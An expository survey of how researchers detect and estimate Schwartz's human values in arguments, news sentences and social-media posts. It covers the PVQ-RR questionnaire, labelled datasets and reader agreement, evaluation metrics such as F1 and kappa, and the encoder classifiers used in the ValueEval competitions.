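# Detecting the human values expressed in a person's free text and arguments

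## What values are and how they are measured

In psychology, a value is a broad goal, such as security or independence, that a person treats as a guide across many situations. Most people recognise the same values but rank them differently. A value weight is how important one value is to a person relative to their other values, and the full set of weights is their value profile.

Psychologists have long measured value profiles with questionnaires. More recently, researchers in natural language processing have tried to read values from arguments, social-media posts and chats. Their work divides into two tasks. Value detection means deciding which values a text refers to, while value estimation means inferring from it how much weight its author gives each value.

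Researchers have several reasons to work on these tasks. In *SemEval-2023 Task 4*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2023) describe a competition in which 39 teams built software to find the values behind arguments. They expect such software to help social scientists, and to help predict how strong an argument will seem to a particular audience. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) are concerned with people who now confide in chatbots and let AI agents act for them, because an agent that is wrong about its user's values will misrepresent that user.

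### A definition with five parts

Nearly all of this research takes its concept of a value from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Kiesel and colleagues' version defines a value as a belief about a desirable end state or way of behaving. The belief applies across situations, guides how a person chooses and judges actions, people and events, and has a rank among the person's other values.

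They apply the definition to a short argument: "Social media is good for us. Though it might make people less polite ..." The conclusion follows only for a reader who believes (1) that people speaking freely (2) is good in general, on social media or off it (3). The reader uses that belief to judge social media (4). Because the writer concedes a cost in politeness, the reader must also rank freedom above politeness where the two conflict (5). The argument never states that freedom is good. Readers supply that step without noticing it, and software for value detection has to supply it too.

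The word "belief" in the definition can mislead. Yun and colleagues distinguish values (what a person deems important) from beliefs (what the person views as true) and preferences (what the person picks over something else). "Social media makes people ruder" is a belief, and choosing one platform over another is a preference. Two people can share that belief and that preference but still disagree about whether social media is good for us, because one of them cares more about courtesy.

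### The circle of values

Earlier researchers had mostly listed values, but in 1992 Schwartz published a theory that also described how they relate to one another. He named ten values and traced them to three requirements of human life: individuals' biological needs, coordination with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups. He arranged the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides usually conflict.

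The borders between neighbouring values are a matter of convenience, like those between colours on a colour wheel. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) redrew them to get 19 narrower values. One reason was a study of attitudes to immigration in Italy, Spain and Germany. People who cared about the security of society were much more likely to expect bad consequences from immigration, but concern for personal safety did not predict this expectation, a difference that a single "security" score would have hidden. They also found that some questions meant to measure tradition measured humility, and that concern for one's public image, or "face", sat between power and security. They made humility and face separate values.

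The table gives both lists. Reading down it goes round the circle, and the last row adjoins the first.

| Broad direction | Original 10 values | Refined 19 values and their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thought: freedom to develop one's own ideas. Action: freedom to decide what one does |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and change |
| Border of openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |
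| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Dominance: control over people. Resources: control over material and social resources |
| Border of self-enhancement and conservation | (formerly within power) | Face: protecting one's public image |
| Conservation | Security | Personal: safety in one's surroundings. Societal: a safe and stable society |
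| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping up cultural, family or religious customs |
| Conservation | Conformity | Rules: obeying laws and formal obligations. Interpersonal: not upsetting other people |
| Border of conservation and self-transcendence | (formerly within tradition) | Humility: seeing oneself as small in the scheme of things |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Caring: devotion to one's own group. Dependability: being someone the group can rely on |
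| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Concern: equality and justice for all. Nature: protecting the environment. Tolerance: accepting people who differ |

Two oppositions organise the circle. Openness to change conflicts with conservation, and self-enhancement (pursuing one's own interests) conflicts with self-transcendence (setting them aside for others). For example, defying an authority serves self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. Among the 19 values, freedom of thought probably clashes most with tradition, and freedom of action with conformity to rules. Schwartz (2022) describes the conflicts between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism as near-universal. The theory specifies the order of the values but not the distances between them, so values directly opposite each other on a diagram are not necessarily the pair in sharpest conflict.

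Schwartz's circle of values shows which values tend to conflict, so evidence of one value in a text is also evidence about others. If an author clearly prizes novelty, for example, that is weak evidence that security matters less to him.

The evidence for the circle is good. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) analysed questionnaires from 53,472 people, using 32 language versions. When the groups were pooled with equal weight, all 19 values fell in the predicted order. Individual groups fit the pattern less well. On one of the map's two dimensions, 40 of the 49 groups matched the overall pattern closely, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found the circle broadly intact in a later sample of 9,590 people in China,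 although some values fell in positions specific to that culture.

There are several alternatives to Schwartz's scheme. Milton Rokeach's 1973 survey lists 36 values, half of them end states and half ways of behaving, but has no theory of how they fit together. Moral foundations theory covers only the intuitions behind moral judgement, which it sorts into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The World Values Survey is a long-running series of national polls, better suited to tracking how societies change than to profiling one person. Schwartz's scheme is the usual choice for individuals. The scoping review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* counted 34 articles that used it and 10 that used moral foundations. Kiesel and colleagues' competition used a closely related scheme with 20 categories, which adds a fourth kind of universalism, objectivity,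 to Schwartz's 19.

### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

In Schwartz's first survey, people rated abstract nouns and phrases as guiding principles in their lives. Adolescents and people with less schooling found this hard. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) replaced the abstractions with short descriptions of other people. The current version, the PVQ-RR, measures the 19 values with 57 items, three per value. Each item is one sentence about a person of the respondent's gender. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives "It is important to her to care for nature" as a sample item for universalism–nature.

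Respondents rate how similar the person described is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), without seeing the word "value". Only two of the six options express dissimilarity. Most people think most values are respectable to hold, so their answers cluster near the top of the scale, where finer steps are useful. Respondents are deliberately asked to compare the person with themselves, which keeps their attention on the one goal in the sentence, whereas comparing themselves with the person might make them think about their self-image more broadly.

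Scoring takes two steps. The researcher averages the three ratings for each value, and then subtracts the respondent's average over all 57 items:

centred score = (mean of the value's 3 items) − (mean of all 57 items)

This subtraction, called centring, corrects for differences in how people use rating scales. Some call nearly every portrait "like me", while others rarely do. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, which used a 21-item version of the questionnaire, also gives this reason for centring, and adds that it shows the relative importance of each value. Here are two invented respondents, with only four values to keep the sums short.

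| Value | Ana's rating | Ana, centred | Ben's rating | Ben, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| Security | 5 | 0 | 5 | +2 |
| Stimulation | 5 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Power | 4 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Average | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Ana and Ben both rated security 5, which is an ordinary score for Ana but the highest Ben gave. A rating of 4 is Ana's lowest and Ben's second highest. Centred scores, which subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings, always add up to zero, so the score for one value can rise only if others fall. This fits the theory, in which values act through trade-offs. However, centring also makes a person who cares intensely about many things indistinguishable from a lukewarm person with the same priorities.

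Estimates made from text are judged against questionnaire scores, so errors in the questionnaire matter. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the items for one value correlate more strongly with each other. Schwartz and Cieciuch found a mean alpha of 0.70 for the 19 values, 0.76 for the 10 and 0.84 for the four broad directions. Alpha was low for achievement (0.60), personal security (0.58) and especially humility (0.47). They suspect that no set of similar questions would raise the figure for humility much, because humility can express either concern for others or compliance with what others expect. In Wang and colleagues' Chinese results, alpha ranged from 0.47, again for humility, to 0.81.

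These figures limit every later comparison because, in classical test theory, random error keeps a score's correlation with any other measure from exceeding the square root of the score's reliability. If alpha stands in for reliability, even a perfect estimate of someone's true weight on a typical value would correlate at only about 0.84 with the questionnaire score (√0.70), and at about 0.69 for humility (√0.47). It makes sense to judge text-based estimates against those limits rather than against 1.

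Another benchmark is how well a person's old questionnaire predicts a new one. The published studies retest people after long intervals, so the results mix measurement error with real change. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, surveyed 465 high-school students four times over three years. Correlations over the whole period ranged from 0.30 for freedom of action to 0.56 for obeying rules. Adults' values are more stable. An earlier study by Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people who were in their twenties at the outset and measured the ten broader values. The average correlation was 0.69 across the first four-year gap and 0.77 across the second. The review *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing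 Schwartz's Value Orientations* covers 25 adult samples and reports moderate to high stability, even through potentially life-changing events. A four-year-old questionnaire is therefore a hard benchmark to beat for any method that works from a few messages.

Average value scores are hard to compare between countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that the items measure much the same values in each of their 49 groups, with some doubt over power and achievement. They did not find that equal scores mean equal importance across groups. Researchers can safely compare how values rank within each country, or what each value correlates with there, but a higher national average on tradition may partly reflect translation or how people there use the scale.

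### Three questions about one sentence

For an example involving the value conformity–rules, suppose a concert hall steward messages a colleague, "For once, never mind the rules, let her in without a ticket."

Does the text refer to the value? Yes, by name.

Does the author endorse it there? No. The steward is setting the rules aside, apparently out of kindness.

The steward may care a great deal about following rules in general. They might, for example, score +0.9 on conformity–rules in the PVQ-RR, where the midpoint of the 49 group averages is about −0.26. Someone strict about rules would write "for once" when making an exception. But someone who cares little about rules might also write it to sound respectable, and the message doesn't contain enough to tell which is true of the steward.

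Confusing these questions leads to predictable mistakes. Software that counts how often an author mentions tradition will give a high score to someone who frequently attacks it. Counting only the mentions that the author endorses fixes this, but which values come up still depends largely on the topic. In a thread on burglary, nearly everyone writes in favour of security, including people who rank it near the bottom of their values. The competition task of Kiesel and colleagues was to say whether an argument "resorts to" a value. A correct answer describes the argument's reasoning but does not establish the author's priorities.

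### Scores for detection and agreement

Researchers evaluate value detection by comparing the software's labels with labels from human readers. Accuracy, the share of decisions that match, is a poor measure when a value is rare. If readers marked 40 of 200 sentences as referring to security, software that never reports security would be 80% accurate despite missing all 40.

Precision and recall expose this. If the software flags 50 sentences and 30 of them are among the readers' 40, its precision is 30/50, or 0.60: the share of its flags that are correct. Its recall is 30/40, or 0.75: the share of the true cases that it found. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

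F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so flagging everything, which guarantees perfect recall, does not earn a high score. Software that flags nothing gets an F1 of 0.

With 20 categories there are 20 such scores, and macro-F1 gives them equal weight. Suppose that only 5 of the 200 sentences refer to hedonism, and that the software flags 5 sentences and gets one right, for an F1 of 0.20. Macro-F1 over the two values is then about 0.43, although security is eight times as common. Micro-F1, which pools all the decisions before scoring, would be 0.62 and nearly hide the failure on hedonism. Kiesel and colleagues chose macro-F1 so that each category would count the same. They average precision and recall over the categories and then combine the two averages, which usually gives almost the same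 result as averaging the F1 scores.

Human readers disagree too, and raw percentages flatter them in the same way. If two readers each mark a tenth of sentences as hedonism at random, they will agree on 82% of sentences (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agreement coefficient subtracts what chance would produce:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If readers would agree on 82% of sentences by chance and actually agree on 91%, their score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is the standard version for two readers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha, works with any number of readers and allows for missing labels.

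### Two kinds of correlation

Value estimation produces numbers rather than labels, so researchers judge it by correlation, which ranges from −1 (a perfect negative linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect positive linear relation). The validity of text-based estimates is their correlation with people's questionnaire scores. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two sets of numbers have in common, so a validity of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

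The correlation between estimated and actual scores measures different things depending on whether a researcher computes it across all 19 values for one person or across many people for one value.

Correlating across one person's values is a problem because most people rank values alike. In the data of Schwartz and Cieciuch, the two kinds of benevolence and the two kinds of self-direction rank highest, and the two kinds of power rank lowest, well below everything else. The table illustrates the problem with a program that reads no text and gives every person the same typical profile. Its estimates are the rounded midpoints of the 49 group averages for five of the values, and the three people are invented.

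| Value | Estimate for everyone | Carla's actual score | Dev's actual score | Elif's actual score | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence–caring | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | none |
| Self-direction–action | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | none |
| Stimulation | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | none |
| Tradition | −0.7 | −1.5 | 0.6 | −0.9 | none |
| Power–dominance | −1.4 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −0.4 | none |
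| Correlation across the person's values | | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.80 | |

The program looks impressive when scored down the columns. It gets 0.69 even for Dev, despite missing his attachment to tradition, which is the most distinctive thing about him. Along the rows, it can't track how people differ, because it gives everyone the same estimate for a given value, such as −0.7 for tradition.

Real data show the same inflation. When Vecchione and colleagues compared each student's whole profile over time, the average correlation was 0.66. When they compared only how each student departed from the typical ranking, it was 0.45. The difference is roughly how much sharing the typical ranking raised the first correlation.

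The shared ranking does not raise a correlation computed across people on one value. That correlation can still be above zero even if the program reads none of the text, for example if it uses each person's age and older people in the sample care more about tradition. Age is then real information about how people differ, and it belongs in a prior, an estimate made before reading anything the person wrote. A text-based method has to improve on that prior to show that the words themselves were informative.

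## How texts are labelled with values, and how far readers agree

Value-detection software is trained on texts that people have labelled, and researchers test it against more labels of the same kind. In practice, "detecting a value" means reproducing the answers that particular readers gave to a particular question. The main collections of labelled texts differ in who the readers were and what they were asked.

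### Arguments judged by crowdworkers

Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, built the first collection of arguments labelled with values. Each of its 5,270 arguments has a conclusion, a stance for or against it, and a premise that gives the reason. The 54 value labels combine the concrete goals in Schwartz's surveys, such as "be polite" or "have a safe country", with some from three other lists.

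Three crowdworkers judged every argument on every value, making about 850,000 yes-or-no decisions in total. They were told to imagine someone using the premise to argue for or against the conclusion, and then to decide, for each value, whether that person might answer "Why is that good?" with "Because it is good to...", completed with having or being what the value describes. The instructions described one to five values per argument as typical. The workers took 2 minutes 40 seconds per argument on average, or about three seconds per value.

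One of the arguments supports adopting an austerity regime because it would reduce the country's deficit. Its labels are "have no debts", "have a stable society" and "be responsible". Kiesel and colleagues also grouped the 54 values into 20 categories, and an argument labelled with a value also gets that value's category. "Have no debts" belongs to personal security, so this argument about a national deficit is also labelled as being about safety in a person's own surroundings.

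Kiesel and colleagues merged the three sets of answers using MACE, a program that estimates how trustworthy each worker is and weights the answers accordingly. Agreement between the workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.49. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to the burden of judging 54 values at once, and report that workers sometimes confused values despite having descriptions of them.

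In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) enlarged the collection to 9,324 arguments for the competition described earlier. They used the same procedure, and 13 of the original 27 selected workers returned to label the new material. One argument opposes ending economic sanctions, on the grounds that sanctions provide security and ensure that citizens are treated fairly. It is labelled with societal security and universalism–concern. The team also checked 727 arguments by hand, including those on which MACE was split about 50:50.

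Two further facts count against reading these labels as the writers' own values. Workers were told to answer yes if someone could give the justification, "even if you may disagree". And 7,368 of the 9,324 arguments come from an older collection, for which crowdworkers had to write one argument for and one against an assigned topic. A person who argued both for and against sanctions on request has not revealed their own view on sanctions or their broader values.

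### News and manifestos labelled by specialists

ValuesML, a European Commission project, recruited more than 70 scholars of values instead of crowdworkers. As Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overview of Touché 2024*, the scholars read 2,648 news articles and political manifestos in nine languages. They marked the passages that referred to a value and labelled each with the value or values, from Schwartz's 19, that it referred to most. A team leader for each language trained the scholars, discussed disputed sentences with them and settled on one set of labels. Software then split the texts into 74,231 sentences, about half of which refer to at least one value. Societal security is the most common, at 8.6% of sentences, while humility appears in 0.2%.

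Before the team leaders settled the disputes, the scholars' overall agreement was 0.546, not much higher than the crowdworkers' 0.49, and it differed widely between languages. The scholars' task was harder in one respect, because they first had to decide whether a passage referred to a value at all, whereas nearly every argument in the crowdworkers' collection has at least one.

The scholars had rules for telling similar values apart. Touché, a series of competitions on argument analysis, used the collection in 2024, and its task page, *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), summarises them:

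- A mention of budgets or costs counts as power–resources only if money is an essential part of the sentence's reasoning.
- Protecting people counts as societal security if the motive is to avert a threat, but as universalism–concern if the motive is empathy or justice.
- Benevolence–caring covers only family, friends and others close to the person. Care for strangers or for social groups goes under universalism–concern.

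The crowdworkers' labels do not follow the scholars' rules. For instance, the crowdworkers labelled an argument about giving help to the poor with both benevolence–caring and universalism–concern, but the scholars' rules would exclude benevolence–caring. Software that had learned perfectly from one collection would therefore score lower on the other, even if it interpreted every text correctly.

### Attained and constrained

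The scholars added a second label to each value they found. They chose "attained" if the text presents the value as something that is, or should be, at least partly fulfilled, and "constrained" if it presents the value as thwarted or unfulfilled. In 0.2% of cases they could not tell which applied.

The labels "attained" and "constrained" describe what happens to the value in the text, not whether the writer approves. A writer can welcome or regret either outcome. The invented sentences below all refer to tradition.

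| Sentence | Label | Does the writer favour the tradition? |
|---|---|---|
| "Happily, the village still holds its harvest procession." | Attained | Yes |
| "The village still wastes a day every year on its harvest procession." | Attained | No |
| "Sadly, the village has dropped its harvest procession." | Constrained | Yes |
| "At last the village has dropped its harvest procession." | Constrained | No |

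In the collection, a sentence from an English text about puberty blockers begins, "More and more children and young people believe they have to question their". The scholars labelled it as attaining self-direction–thought. The label fits because the young people are questioning something for themselves, but it doesn't show whether the writer is pleased about that.

Because "attained" includes what should be fulfilled, "The village must bring back its procession" would count as attained even though there is no procession. The writer of a demand usually favours the value, but the same label on a factual report doesn't show that the writer does. A writer can also favour a value labelled "constrained". Someone who keeps complaining that the streets are unsafe will collect many "constrained" labels for security, probably because security matters to him.

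In *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), two readers judged approval directly, labelling a sentence's stance towards a given value as positive, negative, or neutral/irrelevant. On that scale, the two "No" sentences in the table would both be negative. These labels come closer to what value estimation needs, but they still don't record the value's weight.

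### Everyday situations and texts made for the purpose

ValueNet, which Qiu and colleagues published in 2022, contains about 21,000 one-sentence descriptions of everyday social situations, labelled with Schwartz's original ten values. One description concerns whether to say "I miss mom". Readers judge how an action relates to a value. A situation like this has no argument to analyse and no particular author whose values the label could describe.

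Some newer collections use language models to label texts. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, used one to label posts from the social network VKontakte as a step in building a classifier. Human readers then check the labels. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two language models had assigned the same main value to each of 1,000 short Russian texts, and two people independently chose a main value for each text from the same list of ten. The two people chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts, a kappa of 0.582. At least one of them chose the models' value for 95% of the texts, and they agreed on a different value for only 13 texts. So when the two people differed, one of them had usually chosen the models' value, which suggests that many texts had one main value and a plausible second.

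Agreement was much higher in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), for which two people marked the values present in 240 texts written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Their kappa was 0.81. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but values are probably easier to recognise in text that a model wrote in response to a value-related prompt than in text written by people. High agreement on such text is therefore poor evidence that readers would agree about real posts.

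### Posts from real feeds

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, ran the largest test of how far ordinary readers agree about the values in social-media posts. They asked 281 Americans to install a browser extension that collected posts from their X feeds. After removing posts that were private, obscene or hard to follow, the researchers chose about 5,200 for labelling. They used GPT-4o to find posts that might express rarer values, so that the sample would not miss those values.

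Then 1,079 other Americans read 30 posts each, covering 5,211 in total, with a typical post getting six readers. The readers rated how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 values, from 0 to 6. To save time, the form started with broad groups of values and showed the narrower values in a group only if the reader had marked that group as present. All the readers had completed a short training exercise and passed a basic test on what the values mean.

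To compare two readers of a post, Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by each reader's ratings and correlated the two rankings. They averaged the correlations over the posts and did the same for several kinds of software.

| What each reader's ratings were compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given instructions only | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other readers | 0.260 |
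| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 0.294 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, adjusted to the individual reader | 0.334 |

Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples. The examples here were the 600 posts that readers agreed on most from a random sample of 1,000, each paired with its average ratings. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's ratings matched a single reader's about as well as the average ratings of eight or more other people did.

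The adjustment in the last row relies on 25 calibration questions, each about one value in one post. To find questions that separate readers, the researchers had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on every value and looked for the main patterns in their disagreements. They took the most revealing pair of post and value from each of the 25 strongest patterns. One question is how far the post "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism, and another is how far it reflects novelty. A separate statistical model for each value then combined a reader's 25 answers with the fine-tuned model's ratings to predict how that reader would rate a new post. The software was tested on new posts, but it had already trained on the same readers' ratings of other posts, so it is less certain how well it would work for a newcomer who answers the 25 questions.

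Epstein and colleagues warn that their correlation measure understates agreement. Suppose two readers each see a single value in a post and rate the other 18 at zero. If they pick different values, the correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree on 17 of the 19. If both rate everything at zero, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the post is left out of the average. The researchers therefore advise using the figures to compare readers with software, not as absolute measures of quality.

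The figures could also be too high, because readers saw some values in nearly every post. Even posts that GPT-4o had not picked out for humility got an average humility rating of 1.35, compared with 0.21 for personal security. Two people who share such habits will produce somewhat similar rankings even if they read different posts, much as a typical value profile correlates with almost anyone's. Part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from learning which values readers tend to mark, whatever the post. GPT-4o had particular room to improve on humility, since the posts it had picked out for that value scored only 1.43, close to the 1.35 for the others.

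Average distance from the consensus, a simpler measure, gives the same order. On the scale from 0 to 6, individual readers were 1.11 points away from the consensus of the others, and the fine-tuned model was 0.76 points away. Readers differed most over caring and humility, at about 1.6 points each, and least over personal security, at 0.4. The figure for personal security is low partly because readers seldom saw that value at all. Agreement on protecting nature is more impressive, because readers were only 0.7 points from the consensus even though posts GPT-4o had selected for that value scored 3.1 and other posts scored 0.5.

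The readers' comments show how two sensible people can see different values in the same post. One post warned of an approaching solar storm. One reader judged the act of posting and praised it for giving people useful information, which points to caring. Another judged what the post described and wrote about the beauty of the northern lights, which points to nature and humility. In another post, about a football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher, one reader saw gratitude and the other saw success.

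Some of these differences follow from the readers' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, how much readers cared about the value helped to predict whether they saw it in a post. The eight are the two kinds of power, the two kinds of self-direction, the two kinds of security, achievement and stimulation. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. If so, a label partly reflects the reader as well as the text, which is a problem for anyone who uses labels to study authors. But projection cannot be the main source of disagreement, because none of the seven values that divided readers most, such as caring, humility and dependability, is among the eight.

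### Error or real difference

Researchers have two ways of understanding such disagreement, and they lead to different limits on how well software can do.

The traditional view is that each text has a correct label and that readers sometimes miss it. Their mistakes partly cancel out when researchers combine several readers, so the combined labels are more reliable than any one person's. If r is the reliability of a single reader, the reliability of the average of k readers is

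reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If we take the crowdworkers' agreement of 0.49 as a rough value for r, the average of three readers' labels has a reliability of 0.74 and the average of ten has 0.91. The square-root rule from classical test theory gives the highest correlation that perfect software could have with the labels: 0.70 for one reader's labels, 0.86 for the average of three and 0.95 for the average of ten. On this view, software can match the labels better than individual readers do, and averaging more readers raises the highest score it can reach.

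Supporters of the other view, which they call perspectivism, hold that many texts have no single correct label. Suppose that six out of ten readers see humility in a post and four do not, and that each would give the same answer every time. A program that gives everyone the same answer can agree with at most six of them, and recruiting another thousand readers like these would not raise that proportion. A program can do better only if it is told whose reading to predict, and its accuracy is then limited by how consistent each reader is. Scores against a majority label would also be misleading, because a program could score perfectly while being wrong for the same four people every time.

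A direct test of whether disagreements are mistakes or real differences between readers would have the same people label the same texts twice, some weeks apart. Mistakes would tend to change between the two occasions, while real differences would persist. The existing evidence is less direct and supports both explanations. Crowdworkers confused values even with the descriptions in front of them. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) studied moral foundations rather than Schwartz values. It modelled the uncertainty in human labels statistically and found that people missed far more cases than language models did. But carelessness alone could not explain why readers' own values predict their labels, or why 25 answers about other posts help to predict a reader's next rating. Those answers raised the correlation only modestly, from 0.294 to 0.334, whereas fine-tuning on shared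 judgements had raised it from 0.165 to 0.294.

Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, used the 2023 argument collection to try to predict how much readers would disagree about an argument from features such as its complexity, emotional tone and use of irony or storytelling. Readers disagreed more about longer and more complex arguments, but all the features together explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The same approach explained about 10% for Reddit posts and 18% for tweets, both labelled with moral foundations. Most disagreement about the arguments must therefore come from the readers, chance or subtler properties of the text. Falk and Lapesa could not separate these because the collection has no information about the readers' backgrounds or values.

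They also measured how well the majority label represents each reader, by treating that reader's answers as correct and calculating an F1 score for the majority label. The scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, with an average of 0.795, so the majority labels, which the collection treats as correct, match some readers' answers far better than others'.

One response is to train software on the spread of readers' answers. If two out of three readers saw a value, the target becomes 0.67 rather than yes. Falk and Lapesa tried this with RoBERTa, an encoder (a mid-sized language model that researchers train on labelled examples to classify text). The correlation between the model's uncertainty and readers' disagreement was 0.25, compared with 0.16 for versions trained on majority labels. It matched the majority labels almost as well as those versions did, with a macro-F1 of 0.634 compared with 0.639.

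Both versions of the classifier scored about 0.62 against individual readers, well below the majority label's 0.795. The comparison somewhat favours the majority label, since each reader's own vote presumably counted towards it. Even so, the gap suggests that both versions still missed much of what the readers agreed on, and that disagreement between readers was not yet the main limit on the classifier's scores.

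## Classifiers trained on labelled arguments and sentences

Much of the evidence on how accurately software detects values comes from two competitions, ValueEval 2023 and ValueEval 2024. The first used arguments labelled by crowdworkers, and the second used sentences from news and manifestos labelled by scholars. Almost every team in both years started from an encoder already trained on a large body of ordinary text.

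### One argument, step by step

A team from the Technical University of Munich won in 2023 under the name Adam Smith (teams took code names from a list of ethicists). Schroter, Dementieva and Groh (2023), in *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, illustrate their system with an argument against banning whaling, which gives as its reason that whaling is part of many cultures. The crowdworkers' labels for it are tradition and conformity–interpersonal. The software processes the argument in five steps:

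1. It joins the premise, stance and conclusion into one line: "whaling is part of a great number of cultures against We should ban whaling".
2. The encoder splits the line into words and word fragments and represents each as a list of numbers. Layer by layer, it adjusts each list according to the others, so that "whaling" gets different numbers next to "cultures" than it would next to "extinction". An extra position at the start of the line collects information from the whole text.
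3. A final layer turns the numbers at that position into 20 scores, one for each value category.
4. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts each score z into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes 0.88.
5. Every category whose probability exceeds a threshold becomes a label.

The 20 probabilities do not have to add up to 1, so an argument can receive several labels or none. This suits the collection, in which about nine in ten arguments have at least two labels. The invented probabilities below show how much the threshold matters.

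| Value | Probability | Label if the threshold is 0.5 | Label if the threshold is 0.26 | Crowdworkers' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.91 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conformity–interpersonal | 0.34 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Universalism–tolerance | 0.29 | No | Yes | No |
| Universalism–nature | 0.12 | No | No | No |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.26 recovers a correct label here, at the price of a false one.

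### Training and the loss function

Before training on labelled arguments, the final layer's probabilities are meaningless. Training adjusts the numerical weights inside the encoder and the final layer to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The usual loss for this task is binary cross-entropy, which the runner-up used, as Balikas describes in *John-Arthur at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023). For one argument and one category with probability p, it is

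loss = −ln(p) if the category is among the readers' labels

loss = −ln(1 − p) if it is not

In the table, tradition adds only 0.09 to the loss, because its probability was high and the label was present. Conformity–interpersonal adds 1.08. The false label for tolerance adds 0.34 whatever the threshold, because the loss depends only on the probabilities.

This loss is lowest on average when the probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 30% of the arguments given a probability of 0.3 have the label. For a value found in one argument in twenty, the best guess without evidence is therefore 0.05, and even fairly good evidence may leave the probability below 0.5.

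Training an encoder for too long makes it memorise its examples, and its loss on other arguments starts to rise. Schroter and colleagues regularly checked each model on 500 arguments held out from its training, and stopped when three checks in a row brought no improvement. They judged improvement by loss for half of their models and by F1 score for the other half. In one run, the loss was lowest at the third check, while F1 peaked at the fourth.

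### Choosing the threshold

Both leading teams chose a threshold much lower than 0.5, which seems the natural choice. Schroter and colleagues tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on 300 arguments that none of their models had trained on, and kept 0.26 because it gave the highest F1. Balikas used 0.2.

A little algebra explains why low thresholds work. Another way to write F1 is

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all true cases)

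For the 200 sentences in the earlier security example, this is 2 × 30 / (50 + 40), or 0.67. Flagging one more text adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction. If the text has probability p of carrying the value, the flag also adds 2p to the top on average. The score therefore rises whenever p is more than half of the current F1. A system that scores about 0.56 should flag anything above roughly 0.28, which is close to what the Munich team found by trial. The rule is only a guide, because it assumes accurate probabilities and considers one category at a time.

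The rule also implies that each category should have its own threshold, lower for values that are harder to detect. Balikas found this promising in early experiments but did not use it in the competition. Rare values have too few examples to set a reliable threshold. Only about 1.5% of the test arguments refer to hedonism, so 300 similar arguments would contain four or five that do. Schroter and colleagues also submitted a version with a separately fitted decision for each category, which scored slightly lower than the single-threshold version, 0.54 against 0.56.

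### Averaging several models

The winning system averaged the probabilities from 12 models before applying the threshold. The team used two encoders, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, both improved versions of BERT. They trained each encoder with each stopping criterion, and repeated each of the four set-ups on three random splits of the data. Averaging helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes, because these partly cancel.

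Combining 12 models added little to the winning score, most of which came from training one good encoder well. After the competition, Schroter and colleagues found that one DeBERTa model scored 0.55 on the same test and that three together scored 0.57, slightly better than all 12. They had chosen 12 because that version did slightly better on their own 500 test arguments. Balikas also reached 0.55 with a single, larger DeBERTa model.

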